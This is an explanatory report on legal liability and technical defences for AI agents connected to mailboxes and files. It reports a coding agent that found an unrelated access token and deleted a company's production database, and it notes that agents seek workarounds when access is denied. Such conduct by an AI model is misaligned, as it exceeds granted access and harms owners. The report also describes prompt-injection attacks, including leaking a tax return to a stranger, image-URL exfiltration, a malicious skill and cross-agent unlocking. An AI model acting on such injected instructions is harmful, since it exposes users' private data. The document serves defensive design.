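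The terms of service will probably make it hard for users to pass the cost on to the developer. Developers of early agent devices generally used their terms to disclaim responsibility for what the product did, and also asked users to cover claims arising from its use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, for example because they are grossly unfair or too well hidden, but users can't count on that.

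A business that offers an agent to the public has less room to avoid responsibility. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that a discount was available when it wasn't, and the airline refused to honor it. When the customer brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Lee and colleagues rightly describe it as a simple consumer case that doesn't bind American courts, but it does show how unattractive the defense sounds when a company tries it.

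California has since ruled out a broader version of that defense. A 2025 law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether other people were partly at fault.

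One way to build such a case is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It suits AI agents poorly. O'Keefe points out that the employee must first have committed a legal wrong, and an agent without duties can't commit one. Cheong and colleagues add that courts decide what counts as part of the job partly by considering human matters such as personal motives.

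A claim based on the defendant's own carelessness avoids both difficulties. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes two forms. In negligent hiring, someone chooses an agent that is likely to cause harm and puts it where it can. In negligent supervision, someone fails to train or oversee it properly. In an office, the question would be whether a sensible employer would have connected this agent to the payroll inbox with permission to send, and nobody would have to decide what the agent intended.

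The provider trains the model or runs the service, so it can usually do the most to prevent a failure. Courts have begun to let claims against providers go ahead. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a 14-year-old who died after using a companion chatbot. A federal court in Florida allowed several claims about the product's design and whether the harm was foreseeable to proceed. The court didn't rule on the company's liability, and it didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person.

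A user whose agent leaked a tax return would find it harder to prove what went wrong. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the harness, and a third may run the mail service. From outside, a leak caused by poor training can look the same as one caused by a careless system prompt. Cheong and colleagues suggest requiring the defendant to disprove fault when it holds the relevant evidence. They cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes companies liable for defective products without proof of negligence. The directive also lets courts presume some facts that an injured person would struggle to prove.

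### What if the user has signed a non-disclosure agreement?

Many users have themselves promised to keep information confidential. A consultant might sign a non-disclosure agreement with a client, receive the client's sales figures by email and later connect an agent to the mailbox. The agent may then retrieve the figures in any search that matches them, even though the consultant has done nothing with them.

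The National Law Review's *Loose Lips, Large Language Models* (2026) warns that putting confidential material into an AI tool may breach a confidentiality agreement even if the agreement never mentions AI. The material reaches a technology company that isn't a permitted recipient, under terms the client never accepted. Most of these agreements were written before AI was widely used and typically prohibit disclosure to "third parties", so it is often unclear how they apply to an agent.

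The consultant could also breach the agreement by showing the figures to a bookkeeper, but agreements often allow disclosure to employees and advisers, sometimes only if they accept a duty of confidentiality too. An agent can't accept that duty by signing a document, as a bookkeeper can, so the consultant would need a suitable commitment from the agent's provider, and the agreement would have to allow disclosure to the provider.

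Some newer agreements prohibit entering confidential information into any AI tool, even one that doesn't train on it. Others permit business products that isolate each customer's data, don't train on it and meet stated security standards. Under the stricter agreements, the consultant would have to keep the client's mail where the agent can't reach it. Telling the agent to ignore the client's messages might not be enough, because the provider could receive their text as soon as a search returned them.

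The client can sue the consultant, whatever the agent did. The consultant may then try to recover the money from the provider, but the terms of service may let them recover little of it. A person who connects an agent to a mailbox containing other people's confidential information may therefore be the only one who has made those people any promise.

### Why damages come too late

Even a successful lawsuit doesn't make leaked information secret again. If a bookkeeper steals $5,000, a court can order the bookkeeper to repay it, which puts the client roughly back where they started. If an agent sends a tax return to a stranger, a court can award money and perhaps order the stranger to delete the file, but it can't make the stranger forget what it said, and it may never find out who the stranger is. The harm is also hard to price. A stolen account number might lead to a definite loss, but few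 people could say how much they should be paid if their employer learned about an illness.

The threat of damages can prevent harm by making someone careful beforehand. A bookkeeper feels that threat when deciding whether to send the file. Since an agent doesn't feel it, the threat has to influence people earlier, when the provider decides how much to spend on safety or a business decides which mailboxes to connect.

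That earlier pressure may be too weak. Suppose a wave of attacks on a million users succeeds 2,100 times, as estimated earlier, and each success costs the victim $1,000. If only one victim in 20 traces the leak and wins compensation, the provider pays $105,000. A $500,000 safeguard that stopped every attack would prevent $2.1 million in losses, but it would cost the provider more than it saved in compensation. Apart from the earlier estimate, these numbers are invented, and bad publicity or a regulator's fine could change the result. Rules that make claims easier to prove would help too, because a larger share of victims would recover their losses.

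Kolt quotes a comparison by the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel that explains why people accept so little supervision of human agents. Fiduciary duties rely on deterrence instead of checking everything in advance, much as criminal law punishes bank robbers instead of searching every customer at the door. Deterrence takes little effort and usually works, because most customers don't want to go to prison. An AI agent has no such fear, so its actions have to be checked in advance. If it handles the morning's mail, software has to check each tool call before anything leaves the mailbox, and the people with a reason to install that software are those who can be sued.

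## What can permissions on accounts, folders and tools enforce?

The mail service rejects any request outside the token's scope, so the simplest way to enforce "send nothing" would be a token that can only read mail and save drafts.

### How the agent gets its token

Most mail and file services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets people give software access to an account without handing over their password. When a user connects an agent to Gmail, the exchange goes roughly like this:

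1. The harness sends the user's browser to Google with the agent's registered ID and a list of the scopes it wants.
2. Google asks the user to sign in and shows a consent screen describing what the agent could do.
3. The user approves, and Google sends the browser back to the harness with a one-time code.
4. The harness sends Google the code, along with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token. It usually also gets a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new access tokens later.
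5. The harness attaches the access token to every request it makes to Gmail.

The model takes no part in this process. If the harness asks for more than one scope beyond basic sign-in, the user sees a granular permission consent screen and can grant some scopes and refuse others, according to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*. Access tokens usually expire after about an hour, but that offers little protection while the harness holds a refresh token, which typically works until someone revokes it.

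### What the scopes allow

The table lists the Gmail and Drive scopes that matter most for a mail assistant.

| Scope | What it permits | Google's category |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | View labels and headers, but not the body of a message | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | View all messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Send email | Sensitive |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
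| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently without going through the trash | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | Everything above, plus immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |
| drive.file | See, edit, create and delete only the files the user uses with this app | Recommended |
| drive.readonly | View all files | Restricted |
| drive | See, edit, create and delete all files | Restricted |

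Every Gmail scope that allows software to save drafts also allows it to send email. Google's *Method* page on creating a draft lists gmail.compose, gmail.modify and full access, any one of which is enough, and the same is true for sending a draft. A separate compose scope for add-ons works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, but it also allows both.

A Gmail token alone therefore can't let an agent create drafts without also letting it send email. The user could grant gmail.readonly and have the agent write its replies to a text file, as in the setup *Agentic Email* describes. Otherwise, the token permits sending, and the harness has to withhold the send operation from the model.

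In Outlook, an agent needs the Mail.ReadWrite permission to create a draft and a separate one, Mail.Send, to send email. Microsoft's description of a closely related permission for shared mailboxes, *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, explicitly excludes sending. But Mail.ReadWrite also lets the agent delete messages, so this separation would not have protected Summer Yue's emails.

Gmail's scopes also can't limit access by date, sender or recipient, so the user can't restrict a token to today's mail. Google reviews sending less strictly than reading. An app that stores or transmits restricted data on servers must pass a security assessment, which gmail.send on its own doesn't trigger. That makes sense if the worry is a company collecting people's mail. But if an agent already has a tax return in its context window, the danger is that it will email the return to someone who shouldn't have it.

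Drive gives the user a better option with the drive.file scope, which lets them give an agent access to one document without opening the rest of the folder. The agent could still edit or delete that document as well as read it. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad access if their app only uploads, downloads or deletes specific files. Developers can still make a case for the broader scope if their agent searches the whole Drive, which is one of the main things people want an agent to do.

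### Checking each call against rules

A policy checker can draw finer distinctions. It is a program between the model and the tools that looks at each tool call and returns one of three answers:

decide(agent, action, resource, circumstances) → allow, deny or hold

The agent is whichever one made the call, the action might be "save draft", and the resource might be a particular file. Circumstances include the time, the recipient and how many messages the agent has already handled. "Hold" means that the call waits for a decision from someone or something other than the agent. For the morning's mail, the rules might look like this:

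```
DENY everything, except:

Permissions can depend on the details of each action. For example, a set of rules can allow an agent to read a message if it arrived today, and to save a draft if the recipient wrote to the user today and the draft has no attachment. The same rules can hold the agent's request to open a file if the file is in the "Tax" folder.

DENY   send_message    always
DENY   delete_message  always

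If several rules match, DENY beats HOLD and HOLD beats ALLOW.
```

The checker already denies anything that no rule allows, but the last two rules would matter if someone later added a broad rule such as "allow everything in the inbox", because a specific denial overrides a broad permission.

Suppose the model follows the stranger's request. It can read the message, which arrived today. When it tries to open the tax return, the checker holds the call for the user's approval. Even if the user approves by mistake, the checker blocks saving a draft with the return attached and blocks any attempt to send. These limits apply whether or not the message is recognized as an attack.

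The rules only work if the checker gets its information from a reliable source. For example, it should look up a file's folder in Drive, because a model that has followed an injected instruction might supply a false folder name. It should also get the agent's identity from the platform that runs the agent.

### A test of rules outside the model

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues compared written rules with a more elaborate policy checker they had built. They work at Redpanda Data, which uses a version of the system in production and so has an interest in the result.

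The Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement system controls both the agent's tool calls and their results. It can deny a call, hold it, or narrow it before the service receives it, for example by adding "received today" to a search. It can also drop records, remove fields and mask text before the results reach the agent's context window. The service's credential stays behind the enforcement boundary, where the agent can't use it directly.

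The data owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy for each agent can only narrow those permissions. In a company, an employee who builds an agent therefore can't give it access that the data owner has withheld. At home, the user would write both policies.

Millstone and colleagues prove that the second policy can never widen the first. The idea is fairly simple. Suppose the owner allows searches that meet condition q, returns at most n records and shows the fields in set F. The agent's policy adds condition t, a cap of 100 records and its own set of fields, G. The combined limits are

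- search condition: q AND t
- number of records: the smaller of n and 100
- visible fields: those in both F and G

Each operation either leaves the owner's limit unchanged or tightens it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because joining two conditions with AND, taking the smaller of two numbers, and keeping only the shared fields each give the same result in either order. The system similarly combines its allow, hold and deny decisions by choosing the strictest.

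The proof holds only if every call passes through the boundary, the agent cannot fake its identity, and the software that translates calls for a particular service does so correctly. The proof also does not show that the owner chose sensible limits. If the owner mistakenly gives every agent access to the tax folder, the system will allow that access.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 71 tasks in simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. Some agents had only a basic prompt, some also had six written rules about handling data, and some had both the rules and the boundary. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context window, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if it completed a forbidden change. The researchers ran 3,621 trials, including side experiments.

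| Outcome, all four models | Basic prompt | With written rules | With written rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context window | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

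(A judging model scored the last two rows. A second judge gave somewhat lower figures but agreed on the direction.)

The fall in the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2% makes the written rules look less effective than they were. In most of those failures, a tool returned protected data that the agent did not disclose, and no instruction can stop a tool from returning data once the agent has called it. The rules cut exact disclosures from 27.5% to 3.7%. For someone concerned only with what gets out, the boundary helped by cutting that further to 0.2%. It also stopped forbidden changes.

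Letting protected data into the agent's context window is still a risk, because the data is then available to the next injected instruction. In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker and adapted its requests to the agent's replies. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with written rules alone, and in 2 of 227 with the boundary.

Some tasks had closely related variants, which count separately in the raw percentages. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the boundary reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. They also found a bug in their simulated services that sometimes broadened a search or lost its ordering. Without the 116 affected trials, the reduction was 40.5 points.

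The boundary also stopped agents from finishing some work. According to the first judge, agents fulfilled 71.7% of tasks when the boundary altered a call or its results, and none when it denied or held the request. It would probably block less work in an ordinary office, because the researchers mostly chose tasks that should trigger the rules. Only five of the 71 tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, which is too few to show how often the boundary would obstruct work it should allow.

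In a side experiment with Sonnet, controls on which records the agent could reach prevented failures in only 46.7% of trials. Removing fields as well raised this to 69.4%. Masking whole fields and blocking certain changes raised it to 88.6%, and masking sensitive patterns in the remaining text raised it to 100%. Account scopes and folder permissions mostly control which records an agent can reach. This helps explain why they can't be used to share just one line of a tax return.

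Field removal could in principle handle the landlord's request by showing the agent the income figure without the spouse's earnings or the medical deduction. This is easy if the tax return comes from a database with labeled fields. With a scanned PDF, the software enforcing the boundary has to search the text for sensitive patterns, which Millstone and colleagues describe as best effort. Many tools don't describe the structure of their results. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers did so.

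Hiding a value doesn't stop an agent from working it out. In four trials, the agent reconstructed a hidden email address from the person's name and the organization's usual format. In another, it searched on a hidden email field and reported how many records matched each guess, which revealed part of the address. An agent that can search a tax return but not open it could similarly learn about a medical deduction by checking whether a search for "medical" returns a match.

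The experiment didn't test live services or rules about totals over time, such as "no more than 20 messages a day". The released software can hold a call but can't resume it after approval. The boundary also doesn't control what the agent writes in its final answer to the user.

### Labels for tools and limits for skills

Writing rules for every tool takes a lot of work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that instead gives each tool a few labels and applies rules to the labels. The labels record, for example, whether a tool reads or writes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are personal or come from an unverified source. SEAgent enforces the rules through mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what a program may do and the program can't change that policy.

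SEAgent's rules also depend on which tools the agent has already used, a simple form of tracking where data came from. One rule blocks the email tool after the agent has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. In the running example, this would stop the agent from emailing the tax return to the stranger. It would also stop a reply to the user's accountant, because the rule applies whoever the recipient is. Developers can add conditions on a tool's arguments, such as requiring a trusted email domain.

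With four such rules, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. SEAgent rarely interfered with legitimate work. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked two, both because the agent had used Wikipedia, which was labeled "unverified", before trying to record health data or book an appointment.

The zero is less reassuring than it looks, because Ji and colleagues knew the kinds of attack in the benchmark when they designed the rules. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, while Millstone and colleagues' system denies such calls. Allowing by default makes a new agent easier to set up, but calls to a new tool with the wrong label may get through unnoticed. For a mailbox, denying by default seems safer, since a user can usually wait for a missing permission but can't recall a leaked document.

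*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different source of excess access, the skills that people download to teach an agent a new job. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts. One skill, "deep-work", is supposed to keep a local record of concentrated work and draw a chart. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and traces of the user's command history.

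SkillScope runs the same task with and without a skill's suspicious action to test whether the skill needs it. It treats the action as excessive if the task still succeeds without it or if the user's request never authorized it. SkillScope flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. A manual check of a sample suggests that about 94% of those flags were correct.

SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when the user's task calls for it. In tests, this cut excessive actions by 88.56%, from 472 to 54. The paper describes this as enforcement, but the new condition is written into the skill's instruction file, so much of the protection depends on the model interpreting and following a written rule. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to agents missing the restriction among other text. It would make sense to use SkillScope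 to find bad skills and a policy checker to block their excessive actions.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

A policy checker doesn't help if the agent can bypass it. Removing the send tool works for an agent that can only use the tools the harness offers, but an agent like OpenClaw can also run commands on the computer. If the Gmail token is in a file the agent can read, it could contact Gmail directly and send any email.

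In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups stored in the same place. This is according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, who said the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, looked for another way to proceed and found an access token in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage at the hosting provider, Railway.

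A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. So would keeping the token in a separate program that adds it to the agent's approved requests, so that the agent never holds it. These restrictions matter more for agents than for most software because agents look for alternatives when something blocks them, as OpenAI's tests with "access denied" errors showed.

Running the agent in a sandbox also helps. The mail agent's sandbox might contain a working folder and a connection to the policy checker, but no route to the wider internet. If the stranger then asked the agent to upload the tax return to a website, the upload would fail.

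If an agent connects directly to the destinations on an approved list, the list may not stop it from sending files to someone else's account at one of them. Suppose the list includes Google Drive because the agent needs it. A malicious email could supply a token for the stranger's own Drive account and tell the agent to upload the return there. The list would allow this because the network address would be the same as for a legitimate upload. A program that replaces any credentials the agent supplies with the user's own would prevent it.

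It also helps to give the agent its own identity instead of an employee's credentials. Administrators can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee did something, and can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. But an agent with its own identity doesn't necessarily have less access. Nylas, which sells software for connecting to mailboxes, points out that Microsoft has one kind of permission for an app acting as a signed-in user and another for an app acting as itself, which can cover many mailboxes. An administrator who grants the second kind without restricting it may give the agent far more access than any one employee has.

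Instead of using one broad token for months, the harness can get a task token for each job, valid for perhaps 20 minutes and only for the operations the job needs. Someone has to decide what each job needs. OAuth has extensions for describing permissions in more detail and for exchanging one token for another that works only with a particular resource. Millstone and colleagues point out that these help only if the issuing service has the details of the agent's assignment and the service receiving the token can apply the limits. For example, Gmail's ordinary scopes can't limit access to today's messages, so a policy checker in front of Gmail would have to enforce that limit.

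### The confused deputy

These measures control whether the agent may use a particular kind of access, but they are much worse at controlling what it uses that access for. The programmer Norm Hardy named this the "confused deputy" problem in 1988, and David C sees it in language models.

Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, on a shared commercial system. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information. One user gave it the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission, even though the user had no permission to write to that file.

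Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler both a file's name and the authority to write to it. The compiler would then have used the user's own authority to write the debugging file, and the system would have refused the write.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the mail agent because a compiler can identify which file name came from the user, while a model processes everyone's requests as one stretch of text. The harness would need to track where each part of the agent's request came from.

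An agent that lacks permission to do something can get another agent to do it. In a demonstration by Ji and colleagues, hidden instructions in a search agent made it ask a smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent complied. SEAgent blocks this request by labeling the search agent as unverified and tracking the request from one agent to the next.

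The problem remains even when every request is legitimate. Suppose the user tires of sending replies by hand and adds a rule that lets the agent email the landlord. The next time the landlord asks for proof of income, the user approves opening the tax return, and the agent again reveals more than the income figure. The policy checker allows the email because it comes from the right agent, sending is permitted, and the landlord is on the list of recipients.

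A stricter rule could require a fixed form with one blank for the income figure. That would work well for requests the user can predict, but for ordinary correspondence the user wants the agent to choose the words. Filters can catch an account number, but a sentence like "money was tight after the operation" contains nothing that looks like protected data.

Harness decisions that are safe individually can also combine into a leak, according to security research from July 2026. In a hypothetical case, one developer might let the agent read any file without approval, since reading changes nothing. Another might let the chat window load pictures from the web, since displaying a picture sends no mail. A malicious email could then tell the agent to read the tax return and display a picture whose web address includes the user's income. When the chat window tries to load the picture, it sends that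 address to the attacker's server. The agent never calls the send tool, and someone reviewing either decision alone would probably have approved it.

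## Can an agent read hostile text without being able to act on it?

The attack that used a picture to send the user's income to an attacker's server relied on two permissions that each looked harmless. A designer can assume that the model will eventually follow a stranger's instructions and work out what it could do with all the access it has at that moment, rather than judging each permission separately.

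### Taking away one of three conditions

To prevent data theft, the aim is to remove at least one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content or a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of attack. The vendors fixed almost all of these products quickly, usually by closing the route that let data out. Users who combine tools from several sources can't count on such a fix. They may also overlook a route, since any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show a clickable link can let data out.

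Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run on its own; a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions such as deleting mail.

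The user's mail agent has all three properties. Meta uses an email assistant as its own example, and its three ways of removing a property would work like this for the user:

| Property removed | What the agent could still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read and answer mail from approved senders, such as the landlord and the dentist | Help with mail from anyone new |
| B | Work in a test mailbox with nothing private in it | Help with the real mailbox |
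| C | Read everything, but send only to approved recipients or after the user has checked the draft | Unattended replies to everyone else |

Removing A is less safe than it looks, because the landlord might forward a message that a stranger wrote. Removing B makes little sense for a personal mailbox. That leaves C, which the read-only, offline arrangement in *Agentic Email* removes almost entirely. If the stranger's message takes over that agent, the agent can write a misleading draft or copy tax details into its text file, but it can't send either of them. A plain text file doesn't load pictures, so the picture trick fails too. A link in the file could still leak data if the user clicked it. ("Offline" applies only to the agent's tools, since the harness usually still has to contact the provider.)

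The properties can also change during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Similarly, a mail agent could look up the dentist's opening hours before it loses that ability and opens the mailbox.

Some harm needs only two of Willison's three conditions. The polite email led Comet to put files in the trash, which didn't require sending anything out. The landlord learned about the medical deduction without anyone writing hostile text. An agent that reads strangers' mail and private files but can't send anything can still give its user false information. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

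### One model plans and another reads

Removing a whole capability is a crude solution for someone who wants an agent to read strangers' mail and also send things. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model with access to the tools receives only the user's request, while a second model with no tools reads the mail. The harness stores the second model's answers under names such as "summary 1", so the planning model can output "show summary 1 to the user" without receiving the summary's text.

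This works well against the original attack. The planning model can write a plan in which the reading model writes a reply to each message and the harness saves it as a draft. The stranger's request for the tax return reaches only the reading model, which can't open files. No step in the plan opens the tax return, so the worst result is an odd draft addressed to the stranger.

The split does less to protect the data that passes between the steps. Suppose the user asks, "Send my accountant my latest tax return. The address is in today's mail." The stranger has written again, this time posing as the accountant and giving a "new" address. The planning model writes a correct plan to find the address, fetch the return and send it. But the reading model picks out the stranger's address, and the harness sends the return there.

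Google DeepMind researchers identified this flaw in 2025 and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepts the criticism and calls CaMeL the first credible defense that doesn't just add more AI.

### How CaMeL checks each step

CaMeL has the planning model write its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything opens the mail. For the tax return, a simplified version might be:

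```
mail    = get_mail(date="today")
address = ask_reader("Find my accountant's address", mail,
                     answer_type="email address")
file    = get_file("latest tax return")
send_email(to=address, body="My return is attached.", attachment=file)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe what happens next:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
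2. When it reaches `ask_reader`, it gives the mail to the reading model, which has to answer in the stated form. Here that means an email address and nothing else.
3. The interpreter stores every value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Because `address` came from `mail`, its tags show that it depends on text from outsiders.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

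A policy might allow email only to recipients the user already trusts. The reading model makes the same mistake as before, but the forged address fails that test, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user about it instead of sending the return.

The design also improves privacy, because neither the planning model nor its provider receives the mail. Reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer may be able to read it.

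But the planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so it must know their format in advance. An ordinary agent can look at what a tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended CaMeL to groups of agents, which required adding a description of the output format to every tool. The paper describes this as a modest job that developers need to do only once for each set of tools.

CaMeL also checks each step only when it is about to run, so an agent may work for an hour before the interpreter stops it at the last step of a long plan. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the program into a map of its possible paths and looks for any that break a rule, such as "never send money to a recipient taken from untrusted text". It describes any such path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. The map simplifies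 loops, so the software sometimes rejects a safe plan. CaMeL's ordinary checks still run afterwards, because some facts are available only when a tool is about to act.

### Labels for trust and readership

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data and blocks actions that would break the labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for agents. Each piece of data x has a label with two parts:

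- its integrity, I(x), which is either trusted or untrusted
- its permitted readers, R(x), which is a set of people

When an agent derives something from both x and y, the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both, R(x) ∩ R(y). Combining data therefore never makes a label less strict.

Using these labels, the harness can allow an email only if it meets two conditions:

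- every recipient belongs to R(contents), where the contents include any attachment
- I(recipient) is trusted, which means the choice of recipient doesn't derive from untrusted text

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can also require that the decision to send a message come from trusted input, while letting the message's body contain untrusted text.

In the forged request, the labels would be:

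| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mail, including the forgery | Untrusted | The user |
| The address that the reading model extracted | Untrusted | The user |
| The tax return | Trusted | The user and the accountant |

(Only the user may read the day's mail as a whole, because no sender may read what the others wrote.)

The email to the stranger fails both conditions, however convincing the forgery was. The stranger isn't a permitted reader of the return, and the address came from untrusted text. If the user picks the accountant from an address book instead, both conditions hold and the return goes out without interruption.

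The condition on recipients matters even when an email contains no secrets. Anyone may read an advertisement, so the reader sets wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from sending a stranger's advertisement to all the user's contacts. The condition on recipients would block the email because the choice of recipients is untrusted.

The reader sets catch leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered mail. A message from Priya previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both messages has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the agent could send him the reply.

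The same condition would have stopped an agent from sending the landlord details of the medical deduction, which an ordinary list of approved recipients allowed. But it would also stop an email containing only the income figure, because a number taken from the tax return can go only to people allowed to read the return. *SPA* (2026), a later system, explains that the reading model can't be allowed to remove a label because an attacker could use it to pass off hostile text as trusted data. Someone with the authority to release the income figure has to do so, which security researchers call declassification.

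Labels of this kind follow data, but may miss what a decision based on that data reveals. For example, a plan might send the landlord "Yes" if the tax return shows a medical deduction and "No" otherwise. Neither word comes from the return, so both may have a harmless label, yet the landlord learns about the deduction. Costa and colleagues exclude such indirect leaks from their guarantee, arguing that preventing all of them would mean banning nearly every outside action after the agent has read something private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) responds that these leaks can be made efficient, since a series of yes-or-no choices could spell out an account number. *SPA* closes this gap by giving every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that the branch or loop depends on, which makes the rules stricter again.

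### When the plan depends on the mail

Some requests can't be fully planned in advance. If the user says "do whatever my landlord asks in today's email", the steps depend on the email's contents, which the planning model isn't given.

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL here because its planning model works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. FIDES adds a tool's result to the planning model's context window unless that would make the window's label stricter. In that case, FIDES stores the result where the model can't read it. The planning model can then send the reading model a question about the hidden text and limit the possible answers.

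For example, the user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The reading model first answers yes or no, which the planning model is allowed to see. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden value, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A yes or no can hardly contain an instruction to steal a tax return, so a policy can reasonably allow it. The answer could also be a choice from a short list, such as "schedule a meeting" or "send an out-of-office reply".

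A hostile email can still produce the wrong answer. It might cause a fake meeting to be added to the calendar, or cause the email to be forwarded if "forward this email" is on the list of allowed actions. The list limits the damage to actions that somebody considered in advance.

No menu of options can cover a request like "do whatever my landlord asks". The user who told Comet to complete any organizing tasks in the mailbox made a similar request. FIDES can reveal the full email to the planning model, but that makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions. This problem affects some kinds of work more than others. When Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, they found that the right actions depended on what the agent read in 5% of office tasks, about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks told the agent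 to read a file and follow its instructions.

### What the checks cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo measures both an agent's security and usefulness. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. To test security, it plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads and checks whether the agent carries them out.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. Without any checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the label checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The checks alone therefore stopped the attacks in this test, and FIDES's hidden values mainly helped the agent get more work done while the checks were on.

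| Tasks completed with no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on the travel tasks, where the policy permitted many of the tools anyway and GPT-4o struggled to use the hidden values. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Newer models would probably do better still, but no model can finish a task that the policy forbids.

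The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Someone labeling a real mailbox doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which takes a different approach to the same problem and can run alongside an existing agent. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph that shows which ones could have influenced which. Before the agent acts, FORGE traces the graph back from the proposed action and applies rules to what it finds. One rule guards against the lethal trifecta by blocking any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

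FORGE guarantees that actions the rules forbid never happen. This assumes that every relevant action passes through FORGE and that its record of events is accurate. The guarantee doesn't protect against a bad rule. FORGE can use a language model to translate written policies into formal rules, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation may leave out or distort a condition, so someone has to check it.

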